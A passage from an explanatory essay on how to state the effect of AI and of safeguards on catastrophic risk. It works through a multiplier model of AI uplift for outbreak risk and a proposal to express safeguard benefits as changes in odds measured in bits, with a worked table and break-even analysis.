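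These answers make sense if novices are only one source of the risk. Let $s$ be the share of the baseline risk that depends on the step that AI improves, and let $m$ be the multiplier on that step. If nothing else changes, the multiplier on the whole risk is

$$1 + s(m - 1)$$

With $m = 5$ and a total multiplier of 2.3, $s$ is about a third. With $m = 10$ and a total of 4.3, it is slightly more. The definition of a human-caused outbreak included accidental leaks, which novices' skills hardly affect, so a share well below 1 is reasonable. (The respondents may have had other reasons. A person who can do the tasks in a trial may still fail elsewhere, or never try.)

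A multiplier on one step raises the overall risk by the same factor only if every route to the catastrophe goes through that step and the other steps stay the same. Without those conditions, multiplying the 0.3% by 5 would give 1.5%, twice what the respondents estimated.

### Changes in odds

Some people who work on catastrophic risks from AI have proposed a way to discuss a safeguard without agreeing on the baseline. They suggest stating in bits how much it changes the odds of catastrophe, where one bit halves the odds. Suppose a research breakthrough lowers an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 11%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist will call it a huge success and the pessimist will call it a 1% improvement, but the odds have changed by about one bit in both estimates.

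| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after halving | Risk after | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 49.5 to 1 | 98.0% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 11.1% | 8.9 points |
| 0.3% | 0.3 to 99.7 | 0.15 to 99.7 | 0.15% | 0.15 points |

This lets the two separate how much the breakthrough helps from how bad things are, much as the odds form of Bayes' theorem separates the strength of evidence from the base rate. Successive improvements measured in bits can also be added if each one's effect on the odds doesn't depend on the others.

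There is a model in which the odds are the right thing to hold constant. Suppose that researchers avoid a catastrophe if the quality of their work, $q$, is above some unknown threshold. If a person's uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic curve (a bell shape with slightly fat tails) with its centre at $t$ and spread $c$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = e^{(q-t)/c}$$

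Raising the quality by $d$ multiplies these odds by $e^{d/c}$, whatever $t$ is. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore disagree widely about where the threshold is and still agree on this multiplier, as long as they are equally uncertain about the threshold. With a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the multiplier would depend on $t$.

The proposal works less well when people disagree because they are counting different dangers. Suppose a safeguard removes one cause of catastrophe that would by itself carry a 10% risk. An optimist thinks the other causes together carry an 11% risk, so the safeguard cuts the total from 20% to 11% and halves the odds. A pessimist thinks the other causes together carry a 90% risk, so the total falls from 91% to 90% and the odds fall by only about a tenth. They still agree on the survival ratio, since the chance of escaping rises by a factor of 1.11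 for both.

Because the risks are small, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a fivefold increase in odds as well as in probability, and a newspaper that reported it in bits would still leave out the baseline. To decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, people need to know how much it lowers the risk, or at least whether their baseline is above or below the break-even point. With odds there can be two break-even points, because halving the odds changes the risk little when a catastrophe is very unlikely or nearly certain. If a safeguard that halves the odds must lower the risk by at least 5 percentage points to be worth its cost, the baseline has to be between about 11% and 94%.
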